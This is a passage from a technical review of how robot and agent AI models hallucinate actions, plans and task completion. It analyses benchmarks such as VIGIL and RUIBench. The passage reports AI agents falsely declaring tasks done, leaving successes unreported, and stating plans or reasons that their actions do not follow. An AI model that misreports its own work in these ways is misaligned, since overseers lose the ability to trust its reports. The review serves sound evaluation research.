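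The labels are uncertain too. Dorbala and colleagues chose GPT-4 to classify the conversations because it had agreed well with people in another study of dialogue, but they don't report checking that agreement on their own conversations. GPT-4 also received only the conversation, with no record of the robot's movements. By the sixth step the robot may well have moved towards a room, and a true remark about that movement would still count as preemptive.

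None of this casts doubt on whether models invent moves. Even if the classifier were wrong about a quarter of the conversations it flagged, about 60% of the five-exchange conversations would still contain an invented move. But the study can't establish that models are worse at reporting actions than objects.

### Whether the invented moves made the robot fail

With five exchanges, the robot succeeded in 9% of episodes when it had to follow the advice and in 32% when it could decline it. The preemptive rate was about 81% in both cases. The robot can therefore still succeed after an invented move in the conversation if it is able to ignore the resulting advice.

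Dorbala and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between preemptive hallucination and success, but it is based on very few data points. For the obedient agent, the preemptive rate rose by 30 percentage points between one exchange and three, while success stayed at 19%. Between three and five exchanges, the rate rose by less than 4 points and success fell by 10 points. The agent that could decline succeeded most often with five exchanges.

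They also suggest that the ground agent declined because it didn't trust advice based on hallucinated conversations. But in the prompts they print, the model that decides whether to follow the advice receives the target, the recommended action and the camera image, and not the conversation, so it could only have responded to a bad recommendation.

Bad recommendations had at least one other cause. GPT-4 often misidentified the robot's position in the overhead image, even after Dorbala and colleagues drew a numbered grid on the image. This error leads to poor directions even when the model invents no moves.

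The two versions may also differ in the information given to the model that chooses the action. In the paper's prompts, a ground agent that chooses its own action is told its remaining distance to the target and whether its last action worked, while the overhead agent's prompt contains neither. But Sharma prints a prompt that contains both, so it is unclear how much of an advantage the independent agent had.

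With 100 episodes per setting, the increase from 22% without any conversation to 32% could be chance. The gap between 9% and 32% is too large to be chance, so letting the robot decline helped, but the experiment doesn't isolate why.

### The prompt repair

Dorbala and colleagues write that they told the model that the agent couldn't act during the conversation, but the simulator prompts they print for the conversation don't include this. According to those prompts, the ground agent needs to reach the target and will have to answer questions. A model given such a prompt along with an instruction to go through a door might well reply that it has gone through. Some of the 81% may therefore be due to the missing statement.

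For their real robot, they added the missing sentence, telling the overhead model that the ground agent can't move while speaking. They say this helped, but they don't give a preemptive rate before or after. They changed other things at the same time, including putting an orange box on the robot and mentioning the reflections in the prompt.

In the one full conversation the paper prints from this setup, the ground agent correctly speaks of its turn in the future tense, so it no longer invents a move. But it still invents an observation, describing a whiteboard and more desks behind it although its camera faces forwards.

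The repair would be easy to test properly. An evaluator could save the images from the start of each conversation, run the same model with and without the added sentence, and have people label the results.

### Where models label actions well

*Physical Words* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 to label training data for robotics models. GPT-5.6 split videos of robots and human hands into short stages and gave each stage one of 16 labels, such as "pick", "insert" or "push". Its labels were 95% accurate when compared with human labels for 500 random examples. Most of the errors involved ambiguous or incidental movements, such as fingers tapping on a table, which GPT-5.6 labelled as a click.

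*IGRD* (Xia, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label videos of human hands. Annotators checked 500 samples each of the "grasp" and "move" labels and judged 96.4% and 82.4% of them correct, respectively. The grasping label has only two options (grasp or release), so guessing would get about half of them right. The movement label has six directions, and a hand that moves diagonally, such as up and to the left, has no single correct one. The annotators judged the model's labels instead of writing their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with the model.

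Longer labels are much harder to get right. *The Path to Large Scale Dense Video Captioning* (Choghari, Sansone and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Scale, a company that annotates robot training data. Each clip shows one step, and its caption must correctly give a verb from a list of more than 30, the object, and where the object came from or went. The best setup got all three right for 63.7% of clips.

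They write that the remaining errors mostly involve the right verb with the wrong object or destination, but this group makes up 37% of errors, which is the largest share but not a majority. The group also combines two problems. Calling a green packet blue is an error about an object, while a wrong destination makes the past-action claim itself false. For example, "I put the mug in the sink" has the right verb and object but is false if the mug is still on the counter.

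The share of acceptable captions depended heavily on how the clip was shown to the model. Raw video gave 28.7%. Grids of frames from before, during and after the step, with close-ups of the hands, gave 61.0% with the cheaper model used for most tests. Adding the video to these grids lowered the share to 58.5%, partly because the model sometimes described the hand's approach or return instead of the step itself. In one case it wrote that a person put a bottle into a bag when the person had taken it out. But for pouring, where motion matters most, video raised the share from 45% to 73%.

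*Proprioception Enhances Vision Language Model in Generating Captions and Subtask Segmentations* compared GPT-4V's captions of robot videos with and without joint-angle data. Without the data, GPT-4V named the object and the action equally well in videos of a robot opening a door, but its captions lost details such as whether the arm moved up or down. In a second task, it was worse at identifying which bin the robot had used. The test covered just 22 simulated sequences, and the final captions were worded as instructions ("turn it firmly"), so they didn't claim that the robot had done anything.

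### What separates the two sets of results

In the labelling studies, something happens in nearly every clip, and the model only has to say what. In the conversations, nothing had happened since the talking began, so any claim of a new move was false. A model can do very well on one kind of test and badly on the other. For example, on the sports clips in MoHallBench, InternVL3-8B was almost always right about outcomes that were shown and almost always wrong about those that had been cut.

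DeChant and colleagues' model answered yes-or-no questions with 89.2% accuracy, including questions about actions that hadn't happened. But its training data included examples with the answer "no", and the questions weren't about attempts that had failed or not yet begun.

Earlier text in the prompt also affects the model's captions. When Choghari and colleagues gave the model its own captions for the previous steps, the share of acceptable captions fell from 61.0% to 57.8%. The first step in each sequence, which had no earlier captions, was almost unaffected. For the second step, 57 captions improved and 101 got worse. In about two-thirds of the cases that got worse, the earlier caption had been correct.

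In one example, the correct earlier caption was about screwing in a light bulb, and the next clip showed somebody screwing in another. Without the earlier caption, the model described this acceptably. With it, the model wrote "Turn on the lightbulb", which is what one would expect to happen next. This is close to a preemptive hallucination, and it occurred on the same kind of short, segmented clip that otherwise produces good labels. The long conversations in Dorbala and colleagues' study gave the model even more text to continue. (HalluWorld's finding that models are worse at tracking earlier events than at reading the current view suggests that a long history is a burden even when it is accurate.)

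The model's role also differs, since a labeller describes somebody else's movement, while the ground agent speaks as a robot with a goal to reach. No study here changes only the role, so its effect is unknown. The effect of the models' age is also unknown. GPT-4-turbo was already old when GPT-5.6 labelled the clips, and nobody has reported a preemptive rate for GPT-5.6.

An evaluator could separate these conditions by asking for a report at three points in each episode: before the first command, halfway through, and after the robot stops. The model should write each report once with the earlier conversation and once without it, from the same frames. Every past-action claim then needs checking against the record up to that moment, so that "I picked up the mug" is false at the start and may be true later. (Whether the whole task is done needs a separate test.)

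Reports from before the first command are the easiest to score, since any claim to have moved in that episode is false. If 20 of 100 such reports make this claim, the preemptive rate is 20%. For reports from later in the episode, the evaluator should also give the share of individual past-action claims that are preemptive. If the model has to choose from a list of actions, the list needs an option for "nothing has happened yet".

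## Comparing stated plans with what the agent then does

Nearly all the tests so far compare a claim with something that has already happened. To test a claim about a planned action, the evaluator records the sentence and when the model wrote it, then compares the sentence with what the agent does next.

### Three ways a stated plan can fail

| Failure | Example from the kitchen | Test |
|---|---|---|
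| Ungrounded plan: it uses something that isn't in the scene | "I will put the mug in the dishwasher", in a kitchen without one | Check every object and starting condition in the plan against the record at that moment |
| Unfollowed plan: it could work, but the agent does something else | "I will return to my dock", and the robot drives to the table | Confirm that the step was possible, then compare it with the next commands and their effects |
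| Failed forecast: the agent acts as stated, but the effect doesn't follow | "Turning on the tap will rinse the mug", and the water misses the mug | Confirm that the agent acted, then compare the predicted state with the state just afterwards |

The first step is to check the plan's grounding, meaning whether the objects it relies on are present. A robot can't follow a plan that needs a missing dishwasher, so counting that plan as unfollowed too would count one error twice. An object that is out of view may still be present. In *VLN-NF* (2026), a navigation test whose instructions name missing objects, the right answer is NOT-FOUND when the object is absent from the whole region that the instruction specifies. A plan to look for a dishwasher around the corner may therefore be sensible, but a plan to load it assumes without evidence that it is there.

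The mug robot's dock existed and nothing blocked the way, so its plan was grounded, but the robot didn't follow it. In other cases, the command log is needed to tell whether the robot followed its plan. For example, the model might write "I will put the mug in the sink" before starting. If the commands then send the arm to the counter, the robot didn't follow its plan. If they send the arm to the sink and the mug slips out on the way, the robot followed its plan but its forecast was wrong.

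An evaluator can also test a plan without running it on a robot. In *WatchAct* (2026), models watched a video and wrote a plan, and a program then applied each step to a symbolic description of the scene to check whether the final state met the goal. Plans from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded 36.8% of the time, about 60 percentage points less often than people's. In a separate test, robot policies struggled to carry out plans known to be correct. An evaluator who saw only a failed episode couldn't have told whether the plan or its execution was at fault.

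### When a changed plan is not a hallucination

Suppose the model writes "I will return to my dock", and then somebody calls the robot to the table and it goes there instead. The plan reflected what the robot was going to do given the evidence it had, and no input at the time contradicted it. Marking the sentence as a hallucination would penalise the robot for following a later instruction.

Robots are often supposed to change their plans. *KitchenVLM* (2026) describes a system that turns a video of a person cooking into a plan for a robot. A VLM compares the robot's view with the matching moment in the video, and a planner corrects the steps if the two differ, for example if a pot is open in only one of them. *RoboThink* (2026) distinguishes between a robot that drifts from a correct plan and one whose instruction was wrong or has changed, which look alike from outside. If a robot was told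 to fetch the cream cheese when the person wanted milk, it should abandon the original plan.

To tell a justified change from a false claim, the evaluator should check the saved input for evidence that arrived after the claim but before the robot deviated from it. The evidence must be relevant to the abandoned step. For example, a door closing in another room doesn't explain a drive to the table. The model's later explanation isn't enough, because the model could invent that too. If the cause is unclear, the evaluator can replay the episode to the same model without the new evidence and see whether the plan still changes.

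Justified changes of plan, such as when someone calls the robot or something blocks its path, belong in a separate count. Neither happened in the mug episode, so the claim about the dock remains false.

### HEAL: instructions that don't fit the scene

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, tested for ungrounded plans by making the instruction and the scene disagree. They took tasks from two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and gave 12 language models a task description and a text list of the objects present. The models had to return formal goals, such as "the book is on the shelf", for other software to turn into actions. The 2,574 test prompts used four kinds of mismatch:

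- Distractor: the instruction mentions an extra object that isn't there.
- Removal: the scene list lacks an object that the task needs.
- Synonym: the scene list uses another name, such as "washer" for "washing machine".
- Contradiction: the scene list comes from an unrelated scene, so everything the task needs is missing.

They scored the goals with CHAIR, as the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the scene. These are the results for five models in VirtualHome:

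| Model | Original prompt | Distractor | Removal | Synonym | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5% | 12.8% | 22.8% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.6% | 22.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 0.6% | 22.4% | 5.7% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 16.6% | 31.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 6.0% |

Chakraborty and colleagues summarise the increase as up to 40 times the rate on the original prompts, but some of their figures imply much larger ratios. In BEHAVIOR, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 0.41% to 63.1%, about 154 times as high. The percentages are more useful than the ratios, which mostly reflect how close to zero a model started and can't be calculated for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

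Some of the counted errors are also milder than others. Calling a washer a washing machine is a naming error, although it could still break software that looks objects up by name. In one distractor example, the instruction warns the robot not to bump into a printer that isn't there, and the model adds the harmless goal of not touching the printer. Counting this goal as an error repeats CHAIR's problem with negated mentions.

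When objects were missing, the desired answer was an empty plan or a refusal. Among outputs that mentioned no missing objects, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave that answer in 74% of contradiction cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 66% and Llama 3.3 in 19%. With only some of the objects removed, the best rate was 20%. (A partial plan may be reasonable there, so that figure is harder to interpret.)

The remaining outputs often used the wrong objects. When asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom without one, a model produced a plan to turn on the shower. Another model's output stated that there was no cat to pick up and gave a plan to pick up some clothes instead. Neither plan contains an invented object, so both would get a perfect CHAIR score. An evaluator therefore has to check whether a plan carries out the instruction as well as whether its objects exist.

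Some models detected the problem and carried on. One small model wrote in its reasoning that the washing machine wasn't on the list, then wrote that the task implied there was one. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on contradictions with extended reasoning on (36.0%) than off (18.4%), although reasoning helped it with synonyms.

Corrections helped only partly. Chakraborty and colleagues told three smaller models which objects in their answers were missing from the room and asked them to try again. In contradiction cases, the models still mentioned 25–42% of the missing objects they were tested on, down from 66–71%. These corrections also require an accurate list of what is in the room, which a robot in a real kitchen may not have.

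The main experiment used text, and no robot carried out the goals. In a small test with distractors, three VLMs mentioned objects that were not in the scene slightly more often when given the scene as an image than when given it as text, and least often when given both.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models photographs and 6,069 instructions that a robot should decline or question. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined or questioned 39.0% of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model built for robots, 16.5%. On average, models declined 41.3% of requests involving a missing object, but only 2.6% of those that could refer to more than one object. When told to "move the wooden block" with several in view, for example, they usually picked one. In the GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning made models less likely to decline.

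Adding an explicit policy and examples to the prompt raised the refusal rate of Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 from 18.2% to 93.6% on a subset of 1,000 tasks. But the benchmark contains only instructions the model should decline, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Before using such a prompt, an engineer would need to check that the robot still accepts ordinary requests.

### Correct plans that the robot doesn't follow

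Some vision-language-action models (VLAs) write a plan before they move. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one to list its plan, the steps already done and the next step. Its plans were 100% correct on ten familiar simulated tasks, and most of the failures came from its movements. In one example, the plan was to pick up a can of soup, but the arm picked up the cream cheese.

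The proposed remedy also tests whether a movement would carry out the stated plan. After the VLA writes its next step, it generates ten candidate movements. A simulator runs each one to its end, and GPT-4o compares the starting image and the predicted final image with the written step. The robot executes the first candidate that passes. This raised success to 94–97% on familiar tasks. When the camera angle and background changed, success was 45%, still more than 17 percentage points above the next-best method. The check can't help if all ten candidates are bad, and GPT-4o sometimes misjudges small movements or hidden objects.

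A plan can be wrong even when the agent follows it. DreamZero, a robotics model described in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), generates a video of what it is about to do and mostly follows it. In one failure, the video showed the robot picking up bread before opening the oven. The robot followed this plan and got stuck at the oven with the bread in its gripper.

An agent's movement can also match its plan without being influenced by it. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) examines robots in which one model plans points for the arm to pass through and another produces the motion. The second model receives those points, but they have little effect on its output. The plan and the movement will still match in ordinary episodes if both follow the usual routine. To test whether the plan matters, an evaluator has to change it and see whether the movement changes too.

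### Checking a driving model's reasoning against its path

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) checked every link between what a driving model sees, writes and does. The model describes the scene, gives a reason for its next manoeuvre, states a decision such as "yield" or "turn left", and outputs a path of 24 points covering the next six seconds. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged five pairs for consistency.

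The table gives violation rates (100% minus the published consistency rates) for about 20,000 German driving scenes. All four versions start from the same model, which had been trained on annotated examples.

| Training | Image and description | Image and reason | Reason and decision | Decision and path | Reason and path | Any violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 52.0% | 31.5% | 4.9% | 39.9% | 56.8% | 72.3% |
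| Reward for an accurate path | 48.3% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 26.4% | 40.9% | 56.6% |
| Reward for expert-like reasoning | 23.1% | 10.1% | 2.6% | 21.7% | 35.2% | 42.5% |
| Reward for consistency and an accurate path | 30.8% | 13.6% | 2.7% | 17.5% | 28.9% | 38.6% |

(The paper defines the second check as comparing the reason with the written description. The prompt it prints for Gemini tells it to ignore the description and use the image, so the table follows the prompt.)

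The written reason almost always agreed with the written decision. It disagreed with the planned path much more often, so comparing only the model's sentences would miss most of the violations. In one test scene with a cyclist, a model wrote that it needed to slow down, but its planned path had it speeding up.

For the last row, Foutter and colleagues trained a small VLM called Pinocchio to judge the same five pairs. Gemini labeled the 40,000 training examples, some of which contained planted errors. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the driving model for staying close to a human driver's path and for passing Pinocchio's checks. Compared with rewarding path accuracy alone, this reduced the share of outputs with any violation by 18 percentage points and increased the average distance from the human path by about 4%.

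Pinocchio learned from Gemini's labels, and Gemini also scored the final results, so some of that improvement may come from the driving model learning what Gemini in particular scores highly. On 100 examples, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87–95% of the time, depending on the pair. That agreement is good, but people didn't rescore the driving model after its training.

The evidence from unusual situations is weaker than the reported ratio suggests. Foutter and colleagues edited hazards such as fires and fallen cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model both recognised the hazard and responded for that reason in five scenes (7.6%). They describe this as 1.6 times the rate of Alpamayo 1.5, an existing driving model, which did so in three.

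Sentences that match the path also don't prove that the reasoning produced it. As Foutter and colleagues point out, a model could compute its path some other way and write a matching explanation. The test covers only the planned path, because no car drove it. Evaluating a robot also requires comparing its planned motion with its actual motion.

### Inferring past actions and predicting outcomes

A failed forecast is another kind of error, and models may be worse at forecasting than at explaining what has happened. *ActionEQA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Northwestern University, compared the two with 8,795 multiple-choice questions based on real robot recordings. In action inference, a model is given images from before and after an action and chooses the action. In state prediction, it is given the first image and the action and chooses the image that should follow.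 With four options, guessing would get about 25% right.

The 34 models scored an average of 4.31 points higher on action inference than on action prediction. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, scored 63.7% on inference and 53.2% on prediction. People scored 95.6% across both tasks.

The gap varies a lot by how the question describes the action. Averaging the published scores over the robot datasets gives these results:

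| Model | Description of the action | Inferring the action | Predicting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Everyday words ("put the lemon on the plate") | 75.1% | 65.7% |
| | Directions ("move along positive X") | 43.5% | 43.4% |
| | Seven numbers for the gripper's movement | 72.6% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Everyday words | 68.6% | 65.9% |
| | Directions | 28.5% | 39.4% |
| | Seven numbers | 34.9% | 41.6% |

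Gemini's largest gap is on the numbers, which never appear in an ordinary robot report. Part of this gap may also come from the answer options. The wrong options are copies of the right one with a sign flipped or a value changed, so a model could do well by choosing the list that most resembles the other three. GPT-4.1 was better at predicting than at inferring overall, so the average result holds for these models as a group, but an engineer can't assume it holds for any particular one.

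Even a high inference score wouldn't show that a model reliably reports what has already happened. Bao and colleagues filtered out image pairs with trivial motion, so every question is about a pair in which something happened, as in the labelling studies. The test is therefore a poor measure of preemptive hallucination, where a model reports a move that never took place.

The errors they describe could put a false outcome into a forecast or a false action into a report. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was told that a robot would wipe a plate. It mistook a shadow for a wet mark and chose the image with the shadow as the result. In another, a previously hidden chocolate bar came into view, and the model concluded that the robot had placed it there.

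For the mug robot, an evaluator could save the model's forecast before each action, such as "the mug will be upright in the sink", and compare it with the mug's actual state two seconds after the action ends. The evaluator could also ask the model afterwards what the robot did, to get a comparable score for inference on the same episodes. The test should include some failed actions, because a model that always forecasts success would score well on a robot that rarely drops anything.

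### A written memory of finished steps

Robots doing long tasks sometimes keep their own reports and act on them. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Li and Ye, 2026) describes a system in which a VLM keeps a short diary. At each decision, the VLM reads the instruction, the current camera view and its previous entry, then writes a new entry and the next subtask. A VLA receives the subtask and the camera view, but not the diary, and moves the robot.

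An entry combines a claim about a past action with a claim about a planned one. In one example, the model writes that it has reached the radio and will pick it up next. The model shortens a finished step to a past-tense statement, but is supposed to do this only when the camera view supports that statement.

The memory raised the average share of stages completed from 30.0% to 40.0% in a simulated task of turning on a radio, and from 41.7% to 63.9% in sorting a package. On a real robot, the share rose from 62.5% to 66.3% because of one more successful pick-up in 20 trials. Without the memory, the system sometimes skipped a step, such as putting the radio down before pressing its button.

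A false diary entry could cause the same mistake. If the diary contains "I pressed the button" but the finger missed, the next subtask will probably be to put the radio down. The VLA can't detect the error because it never receives the instruction or the history. The VLM might detect it from the next image, but a radio may look the same on or off. The diary also determines when the robot stops, so a false entry late in the episode could end it early.

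Xu and colleagues describe a case where the memory worked as intended. After a failed grasp on the real robot, the model recorded that the object wasn't secure, reopened the gripper and tried again. But they measured only whether the robot completed each stage, not whether the memory entries were true, and they didn't plant false entries to test their effect.

In their radio task, the robot with the memory put the radio back in 20% of runs but had pressed the button in only 10%, so in at least a tenth of runs it went on to the last step without completing the one before. We can't tell from the published scores whether the diary recorded a press that hadn't happened or the robot moved on despite a correct entry. The training data may contribute, since its diary entries came from expert demonstrations, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that reliable recovery would need examples of failures.

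Other work suggests how to check such a memory. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) has a language model compare a navigation agent's memory with its true history and give a score from 0 to 1. The model allows omissions but lowers the score for invented objects or events. *HELM* (2026) uses a simulator's log of completed steps to find actions that conflict with what the robot has already done. It separately labels runs in which a robot continues after a failure and then fails again.

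Such chains of errors may be common. In *EmbodiedExploreGym* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reviewed 100 failed runs by Gemini-4-Argon and attributed 63% of the failures to earlier errors that the agent had left unresolved. The 63% covers errors of every kind, so the share that began with a false memory is unknown.

An evaluator could measure that effect directly by pausing the episode after the robot sets the mug beside the sink, then continuing it in two copies with the same camera view. One copy contains the false entry "I put the mug in the sink", and the other contains the true entry "I put the mug beside the sink". If the robot picks the mug up again only in the copy with the true entry, the false entry prevented the correction.

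## Testing whether a claim of success is true

A robot may still go back to a step that its diary wrongly lists as finished, but a false report that the whole task is done is harder to recover from because the robot then stops working. In tests of these completion claims, the agent works on a task, decides when to stop, and ends with a report. A verifier scores the state of the world, and the evaluator compares the score with the report.

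The agent must never learn the verifier's verdict. If the episode ended automatically when the mug landed in the sink, the agent would not have to judge whether the task was done.

### Two rates of false completion claims

Evaluators summarise the comparison with two rates that are easy to confuse:

false share of claims = false completion claims / all completion claims

claimed share of failures = false completion claims / all failed episodes

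Suppose a robot tries to put a mug in the sink 100 times. Its model reports success after every real success and after 80% of the failures. Here are the rates in an easy kitchen and a hard one:

| Kitchen | Successes | Failures | False claims | False share of claims | Claimed share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 20 | 16 | 17% (16 of 96) | 80% (16 of 20) |
| Hard | 20 | 80 | 64 | 76% (64 of 84) | 80% (64 of 80) |

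Someone who reads "the task is done" needs to know what share of such claims are false, but that rate doesn't carry over from one kitchen to another. The share of failures that the model claims as successes describes what it does after failing, and is the better guide to whether a failure will be discovered. A model can still lower this second rate by reporting nothing.

### VIGIL: reaching the goal and reporting it

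In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen and colleagues tested 20 models on VIGIL, their benchmark of 1,000 episodes in simulated houses. The models get no signal that an action worked. The eight kinds of task range from clicking on a named object to moving things between containers, with limits of 5 to 40 steps. To finish, the model must choose a status, such as "success", "fail", "open" or "closed", and add a short justification. A fixed rule compares the status with the simulator's hidden state.

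Each episode gets two scores:

- *W* is 1 if the final state meets the goal, and 0 otherwise.
- *B* is 1 if *W* is 1 and the model also ended with a matching report.

For five models, the table gives the average of each over all the episodes as a percentage, along with how the episodes ended. Chen and colleagues don't list the last column, but it follows from their other figures.

| Model | *W* | *B* | False report | No report | Correct report of failure |
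|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 24.6% | 18.4% | 0.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 37.2% | 24.9% | 0.8% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | about 10% | 71.7% | about 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 54.0% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 69.9% | 7.7% | 1.3% |

Doubao and InternVL reached the goal about equally often, but InternVL's *B* is 19.7 points lower, mainly because it often failed to report. It ran out of steps without reporting in 66.1% of all episodes, and most of the other episodes without a report ended because it had issued too many invalid commands. Of the 399 episodes in which it reached the goal, 201 ended without a report. After reaching the goal, it mostly kept navigating. The gap between its *W* and *B* was largest on the simplest task, clicking on a visible object within five steps, where *W* was 79.2% and *B*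 was 16.0%.

Claude Sonnet 4 ended about 70% of its episodes with a false report, but the gap between its two scores is only 4.1 points, close to Doubao's 3.3. The gap is small because the model rarely reached the goal, so it had few successes to misreport.

*B* does not distinguish between InternVL's silence, which wastes the robot's time, and Claude Sonnet 4's false reports, which mislead whoever reads them. A correct report of failure doesn't raise *B* either. On the seven kinds of task where the model reports success or failure, a model that always ended with "success" would get the highest *B* possible for its *W*. An evaluator therefore can't use *B* to decide whether to believe a model's claims.

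The two rates of false claims are more useful here, and the published counts for those seven kinds of task are enough to calculate them. Gemini 3.1 Pro claimed success 676 times and InternVL 154 times. About a third of each model's claims were false (225 for Gemini and 49 for InternVL). But Gemini made a false claim after 54% of its failures and InternVL after only 8%, because InternVL rarely reported at all.

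For each of the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, 65–88% of the false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress, meaning it hadn't moved closer to the target or changed any relevant object. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may misjudge the state of the task or may use the report to end the episode, but their test can't distinguish between these explanations.

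The prompt told models not to report success just because it looked plausible. Removing this warning changed *B* by at most 4.8 points for 20 open models and settings, so their results don't depend much on it. Chen and colleagues didn't repeat this check on the closed models.

The eighth kind of task asks for the state of something already in view, such as whether a microwave is open. Claude Sonnet 4 ended with the object in view in 73.6% of these episodes but reported its state correctly in 45.6%. In one case, Doubao reported that a closed microwave was open.

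Some reports may have been counted as false only because they used the wrong label. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a small model for robots, scored zero on these questions because it answered "success" or "fail" instead of "open" or "closed". GPT-5.4 may have made the reverse mistake. If it wrote "open" instead of "success" after opening a fridge, the rule would have rejected a true statement. It completed 13 of the 125 tasks that required approaching an object and doing something to it, and it nearly always filed a report, but it got credit for only one. Only 302 of its 540 reports counted as false were false claims of success.

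### Feedback on single moves

Agents that keep bumping into furniture may run out of steps before they can report, so some of these errors could be side effects of clumsy movement. To test this, Chen and colleagues reran ten models with two extra signals after each action. One indicated that the agent was too far from the object, and the other that something blocked its path. Neither revealed whether the task was done. These are the changes in percentage points for four of the models:

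| Model | *W* | *B* | False reports | Ran out of steps without a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −4.6 | −8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −23.0 | +8.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

Gemini and Doubao reached the goal more often and reported nearly all of the extra successes. InternVL met 7.4 obstacles per episode instead of 11.9, but still left successes unreported about as often as before. Clumsy movement therefore can't be the main reason it fails to report them.

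Claude Sonnet 4 kept working for longer, 10.8 steps on average instead of 6.8, and made many fewer false reports. Chen and colleagues point out that correct reports of success hardly increased, but that is a harsh way to judge the change. Silent endings account for only 8.5 of the 23 points by which false reports fell. Some of the rest may be episodes in which the model correctly reported failure, which *B* does not count but which would be an improvement for someone relying on the reports.

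### RUIBench: newer agents, better cameras

None of the models in VIGIL is among the strongest today. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two much stronger agents on simulated robot arms: Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra. Claude Code and Codex are coding assistants that let a model call tools, which here included the robot's controls and cameras. The 30 tasks include solving the Tower of Hanoi, setting a table and inserting a graphics card. The paper mainly studied how the robot's interface affects success, so each agent attempted each task with 13 different interfaces.

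The agents had far more information than those in VIGIL. They could get object detections, readings from the arm and images with depth. After every reply that moved an arm, the software returned new images from all the cameras. An episode ended only when the agent declared the task done, gave up, or ran out of turns or time, even if the robot had already reached the goal.

Bai and colleagues give percentages for one layout of each task, or 390 episodes per agent. Only one set of whole numbers fits them:

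| | Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | Codex, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 273 | 280 |
| Failures | 117 | 110 |
| Completion claims | 369 | 358 |
| False completion claims | 96 | 78 |
| False share of claims | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Claimed share of failures | 82.1% | 70.9% |

In these counts, both agents declared every successful episode done, so an episode without a completion claim had always failed. A completion claim was weak evidence of success, raising its probability only from 70% to 74% for Claude Code and from 72% to 78% for Codex.

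Completion claims may be even less reliable on a real arm. Claude Code succeeded in only 39.4% of its real-arm episodes, which covered five of the tasks. Bai and colleagues don't report how often it made false claims there, but they describe one episode in which it placed three dominoes without checking the gaps and wrongly declared the task complete. If it had claimed success in every successful episode and in the same share of failed episodes as in simulation, about 56% of its completion claims would have been false.

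In one comparison, the two rates move in opposite directions. Claude Code did the tasks in three ways: with one action per reply, a fixed series of actions, or programs that could check the scene as they ran. Each row covers 90 episodes. The last column is calculated assuming that every success ended in a claim, as in the main test.

| Form of control | Failures | False claims | Claimed share of failures | False share of claims |
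|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action per reply | 38 | 27 | 71% | 34% |
| Fixed series of actions | 31 | 24 | 77% | 29% |
| Programs that can check the scene | 22 | 19 | 86% | 22% |

With programs, the agent made fewer false claims of success, and its claims were more often true. But the share of failures that it reported as successes rose, because the number of failures fell even faster than the number of false claims. An engineer who looked only at that share would choose the worst of the three.

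### Failures that were visible in the agent's own images

Bai and colleagues then tested whether the agents had enough information to detect their failures. They gave GPT-6 Astra the instruction, the task's hint and the last images that the agent had received before declaring the task done. This judge started with a fresh context, without the agent's earlier plans or reasoning. It identified the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. GPT-6 Astra was also the model that had made Codex's claims.

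It also confirmed 95.4% of Claude Code's true claims and 98.7% of Codex's. These figures cover 23 of the 30 tasks. Bai and colleagues dropped six on which the judge had rejected many true completions, such as playing back a tune, which leaves no trace in a final image. They also dropped folding a T-shirt, which neither agent managed. The results are therefore good evidence that many failures were visible, but they don't estimate how well such a judge would do on an arbitrary task. (How far to trust model judges in general is a question for the section on checking summaries.)

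Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without requesting another observation, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way. The lack of further observations doesn't fully explain the errors, because the judge worked from images the agents already had. The next section discusses why a model ignores a failure in its own images.

In some cases the agent described the problem in its report. Codex ended a domino task by reporting that one blue domino had fallen over. In a chess task, it reported that it had disturbed two pawns and that the white knight was lying sideways. Both count as false completion claims because Codex called the function that declares a task done. But anyone who read the whole report would have been warned, so an evaluator should score the text of the report as well as the final call.

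### Checking each action

Bai and colleagues added checks of each grasp and placement as it happened, using the robot's own readings and camera measurements. The checks agreed with human labels for 97.3% of grasps and 80.0% of placements. In one version, the software reported failed actions to the agent, and in another it also retried them automatically.

| Version | Success | Failures | False claims | Claimed share of failures |
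|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 73.3% | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
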